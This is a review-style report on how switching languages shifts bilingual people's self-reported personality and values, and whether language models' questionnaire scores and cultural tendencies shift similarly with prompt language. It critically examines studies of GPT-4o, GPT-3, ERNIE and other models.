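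The results for extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness are consistent with unequal items, anchor contraction or some other effect of using a second language. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because it had no native English speakers. It gives little support to the idea that people adjust to an audience, because changing the imagined employer, who was the obvious audience, made no significant difference to these traits.

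A defender of frame switching could reply that participants read about the company once but saw English in every item. English may also remind Swedes of American or British culture, which they know well from films and television even if they have never lived abroad. But if watching television is enough to make someone bicultural, few Europeans who speak English could serve as a comparison group, and the prediction that only biculturals shift becomes very hard to test.

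Translation can't explain the effect of culture on neuroticism, because the items were worded the same for both companies. Participants may have thought American and Swedish employers wanted different things, or the American company may have changed how they saw themselves. An imagined job interview also gives people an unusually strong reason to seem calm and reliable, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary questionnaire.

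Other Europeans who learned English as a foreign language have shown differences on the same three traits. Combee cites a 2012 study by Kouwenhoven and Van Mulken in which Dutch students told stories in Dutch and English and then answered a questionnaire. Measures related to agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion differed between the languages. In Combee's own study of 28 Dutch speakers, the differences were too small and scattered to support the idea that people with one culture switch frames, but a small effect could easily go undetected with so few participants.

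Chapman used a similar design with 32 American college students who spoke English and French. Language affected extraversion and emotionality, a trait concerned with fear, worry and attachment, but culture affected none of the questionnaire's six traits. With about eight students in each combination, the study could have detected only a large effect of culture. The two positive results may also be due to chance. The study tested two possible effects on each of six traits, and if these 12 tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time.

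### Bilingual women with one culture or two

Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio (2008) concluded that language changed the answers of bicultural women, but not those of bilingual women with only one of the cultures. This is hard to reconcile with the Swedish result. *Language and personality*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes their three studies in detail.

The third study provides the main evidence. The researchers used a questionnaire about cultural habits, such as the language in which people watch television, to divide 93 Spanish–English bilingual women into bicultural, mainly Hispanic and mainly Anglo groups. The women rated on a seven-point scale how well self-sufficient and other-dependent characteristics described them, and the researchers subtracted the other-dependent ratings from the self-sufficient ones. The bicultural women averaged 0.16 in Spanish and −0.48 in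 English, so they described themselves as more self-sufficient in Spanish. They also rated themselves as more assertive in Spanish (5.55 out of 7) than in English (4.91). Neither of the other groups differed significantly between languages on either measure.

The contrast is clear for assertiveness, where the Anglo group averaged 4.92 in Spanish and 4.94 in English. It is less clear for self-sufficiency, where the Anglo group scored 0.30 points higher in Spanish and the Hispanic group 0.45 points higher in English, compared with the bicultural group's shift of 0.64. Luna and colleagues did not report group sizes, as Language Log points out, so these shifts may have missed significance because the groups were small. If the shifts are real, they would suggest an effect of the second language, because both groups described themselves as more self-sufficient in the language of the less familiar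 culture.

Language Log raises other doubts about the comparison. The women came from several Hispanic backgrounds, including Mexican and Puerto Rican, and the backgrounds may have been unevenly spread across the three groups. The groups may also have differed in how well they knew each language. A woman who uses English for nearly everything might not respond strongly to Spanish words, whatever her cultural identity.

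Bicultural women in the study by Luna and colleagues were more assertive in Spanish than in English, which is hard to explain by frame switching. A common stereotype holds that Hispanic women are more dependent on others and Anglo women more self-sufficient, which would suggest the opposite shift. Luna and colleagues argued that the stereotype is out of date, and cited research in which Hispanic women had become more independent while Anglo women had moved back towards traditional roles. They may be right, but the usual explanation for the 2006 result on extraversion is that American culture encourages assertiveness, which would also suggest more assertiveness in English. If both results count as frame switching, the theory needs an independent way of establishing what each culture's frame contains.

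A change of comparison group could explain the direction of the shift without assuming any recent social change. The women would seem more self-sufficient in Spanish if they compared themselves with a stereotype of dependent Hispanic women when answering in Spanish, and with independent Anglo women when answering in English. Luna and colleagues' second study is harder to explain this way, because its 28 bicultural students sorted words as quickly as they could instead of rating themselves. The researchers measured how much longer the students took when "feminine" shared a side of the screen with "self-sufficient" than when it shared one with "other-dependent". The delay was about 167 milliseconds in English and 127 in Spanish, so the traditional association was weaker in Spanish. People have less control over reaction times than over ratings, so a deliberate adjustment to an audience is unlikely.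 Language Log suggests instead that the grammatical gender of the Spanish words may have interfered, since the task involved sorting words into masculine and feminine.

### People who react against the cue

Biculturals also differ in bicultural identity integration, the extent to which they see their two cultural identities as compatible rather than opposed. Benet-Martínez and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002, in research on Chinese Americans. Among those who saw their cultures as compatible, an American cue led to more American answers and a Chinese cue to more Chinese ones. The cues had the reverse effect on those who saw their cultures as opposed.

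Miramontez, Benet-Martínez and Nguyen (2008), in *Bicultural Identity and Self/Group Personality Perceptions*, explain that people with high and low integration identify with both cultures and have broadly similar histories of immigration, so low integration is not simply a weaker attachment to one culture. The paper divides integration into blendedness and harmony. Blendedness is how far the identities overlap, and someone low in it might agree with the statement "I keep Chinese and American cultures separate". Harmony is the absence of tension between the identities. A person can keep two cultures apart without feeling conflict, or combine them and still feel torn.

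The reversal matters because several rival explanations can't easily explain it. If an item is harder to agree with in Spanish, it should lower the scores of everyone who reads it in Spanish, however they feel about being Mexican-American. Anchor contraction shouldn't depend on identity either. But Benet-Martínez and colleagues used cultural images as cues, and people who react against an image may not react against a language.

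If people do shift in opposite directions when they change language, a group average could hide it. If half of a sample scored 0.3 points higher in English and the other half 0.3 points lower, the average shift would be zero even though everyone had changed. The correlation of 0.8 between English and Spanish scores in the 2006 research does not rule this out. Suppose the scores would have correlated at 0.85 if the same people had taken the test twice in one language. Opposite shifts of just over a third of a standard deviation would then lower the correlation to 0.8.

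Blendedness may also limit the size of a shift. Miramontez and colleagues asked two samples of Latino biculturals to rate the personalities of themselves, a typical Latino and a typical Anglo American. People with more blended identities rated all three more similarly. If they see little difference between the two groups, a cue that moves them from one cultural frame to the other should not change their self-description much.

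### Language dominance and cultural identification

*Language Dominance and Cultural Identity Predict Variation in Self-Reported Personality*, the 2024 study of Hispanic/Latino bilinguals, found that people's dominant language predicted how their extraversion changed between English and Spanish, with higher scores in the dominant language. Cultural identification instead predicted people's scores within each language. For example, people who identified more with US culture scored higher on extraversion in both languages.

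Identification therefore helps explain why one bilingual scores higher than another, which is a separate question from why the same bilingual scores higher in English. If cultural frame switching causes that change, people who have absorbed both cultures most deeply should change the most, or change in a direction that depends on how well their two identities fit together.

The effect of language dominance on extraversion is good evidence that command of a language matters. Unequal items can't explain it, because a badly translated item would push English-dominant and Spanish-dominant people the same way. Anchor contraction doesn't explain it well either. It makes ratings more extreme in the weaker language, so if people rate themselves above the midpoint on extraversion, their scores should be higher in that language, but they were lower. Dominance is not entirely separate from culture,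 though, because people who mostly use English probably also spend more time in settings where American habits are the norm.

### Is a changed answer a changed personality?

Language Log points out that Luna and colleagues measured only self-sufficiency, dependence on others and some related ideas about gender, although press reports of their work said that switching languages could change a person's personality. The changes they found were not large, at roughly 4 to 12% of whatever each study measured.

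In the first study, 14 women interpreted advertisements in Spanish and English, in sessions six months apart. One advertisement showed a woman sitting alone on a hill above a lagoon. In Spanish, a participant the researchers called Esperanza described the woman as strong, fond of the outdoors and unwilling to be told what a woman should be. In English, Esperanza described her as uptight and hardworking, and thought the woman had gone there to sort out her problems.

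These changes in how Esperanza interpreted a picture are relevant to cultural frame switching, which is a theory about interpretation, but they do not show that she herself was more adventurous in Spanish. Language Log adds that the researchers did not publish the full interviews or have all the answers classified by people who did not know the language of each session, so readers can't tell how typical the example is. A commenter on the post offered the simpler explanation that Esperanza may speak Spanish on holidays and English at work, and that each language may remind her of what she does in it.

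Studies in this area often don't distinguish personality from self-description. In *Bilingualism and Personality*, Basalaeva (2025) notes that many researchers use "personality", "self" and "identity" interchangeably, and cites Pavlenko's warning against equating how people perceive themselves with how they perform. Some of the Russian–Swedish bilinguals Basalaeva interviewed felt inauthentic in Swedish, as though they were wearing a mask. Someone who feels this way might answer questions about herself differently in Swedish and still deny that those answers describe her real personality. Other participants reported no change but described small shifts in how they spoke or carried themselves.

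Bilingual people also feel different when they switch languages for reasons other than having two cultures. In a study of 88 German–English bilinguals, *The bi-personal bilingual*, Mijatovic and Tytus (2016) found that biculturalism had no significant effect on whether people felt changed. Participants attributed the change to cultural differences, but also to their proficiency, the reactions of the people they spoke to, and a sense of breaking free from their first-language personality. The test of biculturalism was crude, since participants needed only three months in an English-speaking country and an above-average score for cultural knowledge and practice to qualify.

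Psychologists usually define a trait as a tendency that persists across situations and over time. By that definition, a small change on a questionnaire is better described as a change in self-description than a change in a trait, particularly when people keep their rank order. But if a woman is reliably more outgoing in English than in Spanish, year after year, that stable pattern of behaviour could reasonably count as part of her personality. Questionnaire scores alone can't establish whether someone has such a pattern.

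### Which explanation fits which trait

Command of the language is the best-supported explanation for the shift in extraversion. It could explain part of the 2006 result if most of those bilinguals were more comfortable in English, but it does not explain why Swedes who learned English at school scored higher in English. Their scores are more likely due to test items that are not equivalent in the two languages, or to the cultural associations of English. Chen and Bond's results suggest that the audience also affects the shift in conversation.

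The most likely explanation for the shift in agreeableness is a difference in how the questionnaire items are worded in each language. In a 2024 study, bilinguals who identified more with Hispanic culture described themselves as more agreeable, so switching to an American frame should have lowered agreeableness in English, but agreeableness was higher in English. A 2006 study found Americans more agreeable than Mexicans, which is consistent with frame switching, but the same difference in wording could have produced that gap. In the Swedish experiment, agreeableness also depended on the language and not on the company.

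The best evidence for frame switching comes from conscientiousness scores, at least among Spanish–English bilinguals in the United States. They scored higher in English, and within each language, those who identified more with US culture scored higher, which translation can't explain. The Swedish experiment limits how far this finding generalizes, since the American company had no significant effect on conscientiousness.

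Language has no consistent effect on neuroticism. The neuroticism items also failed the 31-country check on whether they reflect the trait equally strongly across countries, which makes differences between languages especially hard to interpret. The Swedish result suggests that the imagined employer can matter more than the language. The direction of the effect on openness varies between studies, and none of the six explanations accounts for the whole pattern.

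## Do language models' personality scores change with the prompt language?

Language models' personality scores often change with the prompt language, but studies disagree about the direction. Using a different translation can also change the scores more than switching languages does. Both problems appear in an experiment by Amidei and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-4o's scores shift with language as bilingual people's do.

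They used a short version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which has 24 yes-or-no items and four scales, each scored from 0 to 6. The extraversion and neuroticism scales resemble the Big Five traits of the same names. The psychoticism scale covers impulsiveness and disregard for rules, and the lie scale detects respondents who describe themselves as better than people generally are. Most of the human studies used the Big Five Inventory, so GPT-4o's scores can be roughly compared with people's only on extraversion and neuroticism.

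The researchers told GPT-4o in English that it was ChatGPT, named the language of the questionnaire and presented all 24 items together. They used published versions of the questionnaire in English, Hebrew, Brazilian Portuguese, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish, which psychologists had adapted and tested for each language. They then repeated the experiment using Google Translate's translations of the English version into the other five languages. The table gives the average over 100 runs of each version.

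| Language of the items | Extraversion, published version | Extraversion, machine translation | Neuroticism, published version | Neuroticism, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | – | 3.11 | – |
| Hebrew | 3.12 | 3.35 | 2.70 | 1.29 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 4.18 | 4.17 | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| Slovak | 4.45 | 4.15 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| Spanish | 3.61 | 4.60 | 2.79 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.81 | 3.74 | 1.19 | 1.75 |

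### GPT-4o in English and Spanish

Spanish and English allow the closest comparison with people. With the published versions, GPT-4o averaged 3.61 for extraversion in Spanish and 3.05 in English, whereas the bilinguals in the 2006 research were more extraverted in English. The standard deviations were 2.41 and 2.26, which gives a *d* of about 0.24. For neuroticism, GPT-4o scored higher in English (3.11) than in Spanish (2.79), a *d* of about 0.14, while the bilinguals scored slightly lower in English.

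Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. An ordinary t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a *p*-value of about 0.09 for extraversion and 0.33 for neuroticism, and researchers usually require 0.05 or less to call a difference statistically significant. GPT-4o failed to reproduce the human pattern, but these results are only weak evidence that it has the opposite pattern.

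Amidei and colleagues instead used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores. It can find a significant difference between languages even when the averages are almost equal. On the lie scale, for example, GPT-4o averaged 4.80 in English and 4.79 in Spanish, but the difference was still significant because the Spanish scores were less spread out.

Extraversion scores varied widely between runs because the answers within a run tended to agree. If each of the six extraversion answers had been an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would have been about 1.2. In English it was 2.26, higher than if every score from 0 to 6 were equally likely, so many runs must have produced a clear extravert or a clear introvert. GPT-4o gave all 24 answers in one reply, so its first few answers probably influenced the rest. Any effect of language on these scores could be a change in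 how often the model produces each type, with few runs scoring near the average.

### A second translation

If a language effect comes from a faulty translation, it should change when researchers use a different one. Amidei and colleagues describe the differences between the published and machine-translated versions as minimal. They conclude that the language effects on extraversion and neuroticism are probably due more to the language than to the translation.

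Their own significance tests make it hard to accept that the differences were "minimal". Of the 20 comparisons between a published version and its machine translation (five languages, four scales each), 10 were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce 0.2 on average. Four of the 10 were on the psychoticism scale, three on the lie scale, two on neuroticism and one on extraversion.

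In Spanish, GPT-4o's scores depended heavily on the translation. The machine-translated version raised extraversion from 3.61 to 4.60 (*d* about 0.44), a bigger change than the 0.56-point difference between English and Spanish. It also lowered neuroticism from 2.79 to 1.15 (*d* about 0.8), about five times the difference between the languages. GPT-4o was more extraverted and less neurotic in both Spanish versions than in English, but the estimated size of the language effect differed greatly between the two versions.

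The nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the two versions are equivalent. At the 1% significance level, an experiment with 100 runs per version would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the English and Spanish extraversion scores.

The results for Brazilian Portuguese and Slovak are more convincing. Extraversion was at least 1.1 points higher than in English in both versions for each language, with a *d* of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. This is the study's best evidence for a language effect that does not depend on one translation, although two translators may choose the same imperfect word if the language has no better one.

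The psychoticism scale had the most significant differences between languages, but it is the hardest to interpret. Researchers use Cronbach's alpha to check whether a scale's items measure one thing. Alpha approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together, and 0.7 or above is usually considered acceptable. In English, alpha was 0.87 for extraversion and 0.89 for neuroticism, but −0.05 for psychoticism. GPT-4o's answers to the six psychoticism items were almost unrelated, so a change in their total is weak evidence of a change in a trait. The scale is also unreliable in people.

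### Is English the exception?

In the table, GPT-4o scored higher on extraversion and lower on neuroticism in all ten non-English versions than in English. In nine of the ten, it also scored higher on the lie scale, meaning it described itself more flatteringly. Amidei and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. Answering "true" more often can't explain it, because that would have raised neuroticism too. The ten comparisons share a single set of English runs, so they are not independent.

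Cultural knowledge is unlikely to explain this pattern, because Brazil, Israel, Slovakia, Spain and Turkey would all have to differ from the English-speaking world in the same way. GPT-4o may instead describe itself more favourably whenever the items are not in English. Or it may be responding to the mixture of languages, since only the English version had items and instructions in the same language. Repeating the experiment with translated instructions would help to separate these explanations.

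### Simulated speakers from five countries

In a further experiment, Amidei and colleagues kept the items in English and told GPT-4o to impersonate a native English speaker born in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or Ireland. As the speaker born in the United States, GPT-4o scored an average of 5.78 on extraversion, compared with 3.05 when it answered as ChatGPT. This difference of 2.73 points (*d* about 1.6) is almost five times the difference between English and Spanish, even though the language stayed the same.

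However, GPT-4o was now playing a human being as well as someone from a particular country. Extraversion was at least 4.75 for all five countries, and it might have risen for a human character from anywhere. The experiment did not include a native speaker without a stated country, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from playing a human.

Comparing the five countries with one another avoids this problem. Extraversion ranged from 4.75 for the United Kingdom to 5.97 for Australia, and neuroticism from 1.05 for Australia to 3.70 for the United Kingdom. Neuroticism thus varied by 2.65 points across the countries, compared with 1.92 points across the published versions in six languages.

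GPT-4o's simulated Australians were also nearly identical in extraversion. Their average and standard deviation imply that 98 of the 100 runs scored the maximum of 6, although the model was instructed to give answers that reflected the country's diversity.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes. When asked to explain its answers, it mentioned Irish "craic" and the Australian "fair go". This suggests stereotyping, but GPT-4o wrote the explanations after answering, and the researchers had instructed it to refer to the country's culture. The explanations may therefore be justifications that did not influence the answers.

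The scores partly match real differences between countries. In a 1995 comparison of 37 nations by Richard Lynn and Terence Martin, Americans were more extraverted than Britons, and Canadians were less neurotic than either. GPT-4o's answers showed the same differences. But real Canadians were about as extraverted as Britons, while GPT-4o's Canadians scored a point higher than its Britons.

### How far the researchers take their results

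The paper's abstract describes the variation between languages as "weak yet significant". The news release from the university (UOC), *ChatGPT changes its personality and adopts cultural stereotypes*, makes stronger claims. In it, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, one of the researchers, attributes the differences to implicit cultural factors associated with each language or country. The language experiment can't establish that, because it didn't vary cultural cues separately from language. Another researcher, Rubén Nieto, calls GPT sociable, although its average extraversion score in English was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale.

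Amidei is more cautious in the same release, warning against treating the scores as exact measures or as directly comparable with human results. The limits listed in the paper include testing one model with one questionnaire, relying on a single translation tool, and treating each country as if it had one variety of English. The researchers propose using images as cultural cues alongside language, as psychologists have done with people. UOC says the team is extending the work to other models, including Claude and DeepSeek.

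### Averaging over many wordings

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had already tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 the Big Five Inventory in ten languages, and combined each language with five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, five styles of answer label and two orders of the answer options, for 2,500 combinations in all. Averaging the scores for each language should largely remove any language effect that is specific to one wording.

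Huang and colleagues compared the average score from all tests that shared a setting, such as Spanish, with the average from the rest. The two averages differed by more than 0.15 points on the five-point scale in only 7 of 135 comparisons. Fifty of the comparisons concerned language, so at least 43 of those showed a difference of 0.15 points or less.

This result does not rule out a language effect. If one language is 0.15 points above the average of the others and another is 0.15 below, the two differ by 0.27 points. The standard deviations across all the combinations were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so that gap would give a *d* of about 0.7 to 0.9.

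The experiment also showed two ways that scores can differ between languages without any change in self-description. First, GPT-3.5 produced 77 sets of scores far from the rest. Huang and colleagues link nearly all of them to the Arabic and Chinese versions and to scales on which 1 meant "strongly agree". They suspect that GPT-3.5 did not reliably connect the numbers with their meanings in these languages. Second, Google Translate rendered the answer option "a little agree" in Korean as "hardly agree". The researchers corrected this, but such an error would affect every item that used the option.

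### Conflicting results for Spanish

Two other studies compared Spanish with English, and neither found the same extraversion result as Amidei and colleagues. The first, *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma, 2024), gave GPT-3 a ten-item Big Five test with ratings from 1 to 7. GPT-3 often replied in English to prompts in other languages and gave no usable answers in Russian, which left 695 completed tests in nine languages. Extraversion was 0.10 points lower in Spanish than in English, a difference that was not significant.

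Agreeableness, however, averaged 6.13 in English and 2.96 points less in Spanish, a difference of almost half the scale. Romero and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 has no consistent core personality. But the Catalan score was only 0.48 points below the English one, even though Catalan is closely related to Spanish and nearly all its speakers in Spain also speak Spanish. Such a large gap between Catalan and Spanish looks more like a fault in the test than a difference in culture. Each trait has only two items, so if the model misreads one and scores 2 instead of 6, the average falls by 2 points.

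The second study, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), changed the format of the questionnaire. The researchers were concerned that models choose whatever answer sounds best, and they also found that ratings depended heavily on how an item was phrased. Some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite. After the scores of the opposite items are reversed, the two kinds should have similar averages. For GPT-4o in English, the averages differed by about 1.9 points on a seven-point scale.

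Li and colleagues therefore also used a forced-choice test. The model reads three statements, each about a different trait and all sounding about equally good or bad, and ranks them by how well they describe it. The top statement adds a point to its trait's score and the bottom one subtracts a point. Scoring is reversed for statements that describe the opposite of a trait. They presented each group of statements in all six possible orders, in case the order mattered.

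Li and colleagues gave this forced-choice test to four models in six languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on extraversion in Spanish than in the other languages. This agrees with the human result but contradicts that of Amidei and colleagues. Both teams tested GPT-4o, but they used different versions, from May and November 2024. The questionnaires also differed. Forced choice measures only relative preferences, so a trait loses points whenever the model ranks statements about other traits above it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their translations, which came from an open-source project, lack rigorous academic validation.

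GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, varied most between languages, and GPT-4o varied least. GPT-3.5 was also the least consistent when the order of the statements changed, especially in Arabic. Some of its differences between languages may therefore reflect a weaker command of some languages. Huang and colleagues found only small differences for GPT-3.5, which is compatible with this result because they averaged over many wordings, while Li and colleagues used only one prompt.

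### Larger surveys and newer models

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 112 psychological subscales in eight languages. They asked the models to play a person taking a psychological test, which reduced refusals. On 43 subscales, scores in other languages differed from English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. Extraversion on a version of the Eysenck questionnaire was 8.2% higher in Russian than in English. By the same measure, GPT-4o's English and Spanish scores differed by 9.3% in the experiment by Amidei and colleagues.

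The largest difference was on a subscale measuring how much self-worth depends on God's love, where models scored higher in Arabic than in English. Comparing seven languages with English on 112 subscales gives 784 differences, so a few of the largest are likely to have a plausible cultural explanation, as this one seems to, even if most do not.

Xie and colleagues assume that people answer consistently in all their languages and that models' answers shift instead. Amidei and colleagues take the opposite view of bilingual people. The human evidence partly supports both views, because people largely kept their rank order while the group's average moved slightly.

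The most recent test found for this report is in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, by Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026). In April 2026 they gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. One of the questionnaires was a 50-item Big Five test. There appears to be no published test of this kind on the leading models of autumn 2026.

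Overall, the models scored higher on extraversion in Chinese and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and openness. Shao and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts. The shifts varied between models, and GPT-5.4's overall profile across the seven questionnaires changed least.

Missing answers complicate these comparisons. Shao and colleagues repeated an item up to five times if a model declined to answer or gave an unusable reply. Even so, 17.2% of items across the seven questionnaires had no valid answer in English, compared with 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. They calculated each trait score from only the items the model had answered.

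This can create a language effect even if the model never changes an answer. Suppose a model answers all ten extraversion items in Chinese, averaging 3.5 on eight of them and 2 on the other two, for a score of 3.2. If it declines those two items in English and answers the rest as before, its score is 3.5. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate analysis by comparing only the items that a model answered in both languages. The differences were concentrated in a subset of items and varied between models.

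The researchers also tested whether each model could still be identified when the language changed, the nearest equivalent to checking whether bilingual people keep their rank order. They trained a program to identify the nine models from their English answers, then tested it on their Chinese answers. Its best accuracy was 78%, against 11% for guessing. When it was trained on Chinese answers and tested on English ones, its best accuracy was 73%. These figures are based on all seven questionnaires and, in some versions of the analysis, on which items a model left unanswered. They suggest that the differences between models mostly persist across the two languages.

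Two other studies compare personality ratings across languages, but not models' descriptions of themselves. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) uses the HEXACO, a six-trait questionnaire, to study how models rate a hypothetical man or woman. With Korean prompts, Claude's emotionality ratings for the two sexes differed by *d* = 2.04, five times the difference between Korean men's and women's ratings of themselves. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality conveyed in English and Japanese dialogues. It rated emotional replies as more neurotic in English, but the languages differed only for some combinations of personality, role and style.

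### Do models shift in the same direction as people?

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, argue that personality tests do not measure the same thing in models as in people. They examine six defining characteristics of personality and find that models' test answers do not fully meet any of them. Models' answers could still shift in the same direction as people's. The table compares the results for extraversion, the trait that the most studies have in common.

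| Respondents | Extraversion in English compared with Spanish | Extraversion in English compared with Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual people | Higher in most studies | Higher in one study, no clear difference in another |
| GPT-3 (Romero and colleagues) | No clear difference | Higher |
| GPT-4o (Amidei and colleagues) | Lower, but possibly by chance | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 (Li and colleagues) | Higher | No difference reported |
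| Nine models (Shao and colleagues) | Not tested | Lower |

Agreeableness scores match the human results better. Most human studies that found a difference found higher scores in English, and so did Romero and colleagues for most languages and Shao and colleagues for Chinese. But GPT-3's score fell by almost 3 points in Spanish, far more than the modest change in people. The newer result may also have a simpler cause, because the models scored higher in English on emotional stability and openness as well as agreeableness. Post-training mainly in English could make models' self-descriptions more favourable in that language. However, GPT-4o's self-descriptions were less favourable in English in the experiment by Amidei and colleagues, so this explanation does not fit every model either.

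Studies disagree about whether models score higher or lower on neuroticism in Chinese. Li and colleagues found lower neuroticism in Chinese than in other languages and noted that this agreed with earlier research on differences between cultures. Shao and colleagues found lower emotional stability in Chinese, which means higher neuroticism. That agrees with Chen and Bond's study of Chinese–English bilinguals, who were less neurotic in English. Because human studies have found differences in both directions, a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it has picked up a culture.

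## Do models take on the values and thinking styles linked to a language?

In the theory of Hong and colleagues, a cue such as a language activates a network of cultural ideas, including ideas about why people act as they do and what they owe one another. If language works this way in models, a Chinese prompt should shift a model's values and explanations of behavior toward those typical of Chinese culture, along with its self-descriptions on personality tests.

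Values and thinking styles also offer a clearer test than the Big Five. Studies of bilinguals disagree about which way most traits shift, so almost any result from a model will match one of them. But cultural psychologists have compared East Asians and North Americans on the tasks described below for decades, and they published the expected direction of the differences well before anyone gave the tasks to a language model.

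### Self and group, object and context

Social orientation is the weight a person gives to the self and to the group. People with an independent orientation put their own goals and uniqueness first, while those with an interdependent orientation give more weight to relationships, social norms and harmony. One test shows respondents pairs of circles that range from separate to almost fully overlapping. They pick the pair that best represents a relationship, such as one between a person and a relative, and more overlap counts as more interdependent.

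A thinking style is a habit of attention and reasoning. Analytic thinking focuses on an object and its own properties and relies on formal logic, while holistic thinking takes in the context and the relations between things. In one task, people choose which two of "seagull", "sky" and "dog" belong together. The analytic answer is seagull and dog, because both are animals, and the holistic answer is seagull and sky, because seagulls fly in the sky. The internal and external explanations in the fish experiments reflect the same contrast. *Culture and Attention*, a review of this research, describes analytic thinking as dominant in Western Europe and North America, and holistic thinking in China, Korea and Japan.

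Language affects how some bilingual people group objects, but it does not remove the difference between cultures. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language*, found that bilingual Chinese people grouped objects by their relations more than European Americans did, whether the test was in English or Chinese. Those from mainland China and Taiwan did this more in Chinese than in English.

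Oyserman and Lee (2008) pooled experiments that brought individualist or collectivist ideas to people's minds by various means. The effects were moderate on thinking and on how people related to others, and small on values and self-descriptions. They ran in the same direction as the differences between countries. These averages may be too high, given the failed replications of the fish experiment. But they suggest that a model that responded as people do would shift more in thinking style than in values, and that both would move towards the culture of the prompt language.

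### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

The best-known test of this kind, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), found the expected shift on every type of task. It compared OpenAI's GPT with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, identifies the models as GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. Lu, Song and Zhang ran each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs.

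Four of the seven tasks measured social orientation. Three of these were questionnaires, and the fourth was the circles task. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives "I respect decisions made by my group" as an example of a questionnaire item. In Chinese, both models agreed more with collectivist items and chose circles with more overlap.

The other three tasks measured thinking style. In one, as Dolan describes it, the models read short accounts of someone's behaviour and rated how far personality and circumstances had caused it. Both models gave circumstances more weight in Chinese. In another, they judged arguments that were logically valid but had implausible conclusions, such as "all things made of plants are healthy; cigarettes are made of plants; so cigarettes are healthy". They rejected more of these in Chinese. In the third, they estimated the chance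 of future changes, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults, and gave higher estimates in Chinese.

The written answers differed too. In Chinese, the models more often said that the answer depended on the situation, or gave a range of scores instead of a single number. Lu and colleagues counted both as signs of holistic thinking.

The study's strength is that such different tasks gave consistent results, since one mistranslated questionnaire item could not also change the choice of circles and the judgement of an argument. GPT-4 might have rejected valid arguments in Chinese because it reasoned less well in that language, but this explanation is less likely for ERNIE, which a Chinese company built.

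The size of the differences is harder to judge. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards", but those standards come from studies of people. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, list the temperature in Lu and Zhang's study as zero, which would make the runs nearly identical and inflate the effect sizes.

Lu and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' training text. Chinese text comes mostly from people in a more interdependent and holistic culture, so a model that has learned to continue Chinese text reproduces that culture's habits. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment examined only the models' answers, not the training text. The researchers told Dolan that they do not think AI has culture as humans do.

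### Eight newer models

Sun and Wang repeated the comparison with more models and more items and found almost no overall effect of language. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3). Each of their four main experiments had 30 to 60 items in each language, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the original study.

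The number of items matters more than the number of runs. A hundred runs of four arguments, on topics such as cigarettes, give a precise estimate only for those four arguments. If one of them has an awkward Chinese translation, that item makes up a quarter of the result. Sun and Wang ran each item at a temperature of zero and compared scores across items, which better tests whether an effect extends beyond a few sentences.

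Their fairest test measured how much the models expected things to change. The models read 30 short accounts, each about two people, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely a prediction about the pair's relationship was to come true. Averaged over all eight models, the ratings in Chinese and English differed by 0.004 points. Two models showed statistically significant differences in opposite directions: GPT-4.1's ratings were 0.23 points higher in Chinese, as GPT-4's had been in the original study, while Kimi K2's were 0.30 points lower. Gemini 2.5's ratings were also 0.23 points higher in Chinese, but that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09), so the experiment could have missed real shifts of this size in some models.

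The other experiments are weaker evidence against the original claims:

- In place of the three questionnaires on collectivism, the models read 60 scenarios and rated from 0 to 1 how likely a situation was to improve. The average difference between languages was only 0.005. But expecting two people to settle a disagreement is not the same as thinking that individuals should stick with their group, so this experiment says little about social orientation.
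- For the task about the causes of behaviour, the models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones. An experiment that gives the same cultural role in both languages removes much of the difference it is supposed to measure.
- The models judged 30 logical arguments with "yes" or "no", and language made no difference. However, the reported accuracy was 40% on one type of question and 34% on the other, although tossing a coin would give about 50%. For leading models this is so low that either the scoring or the questions must have been unusual.

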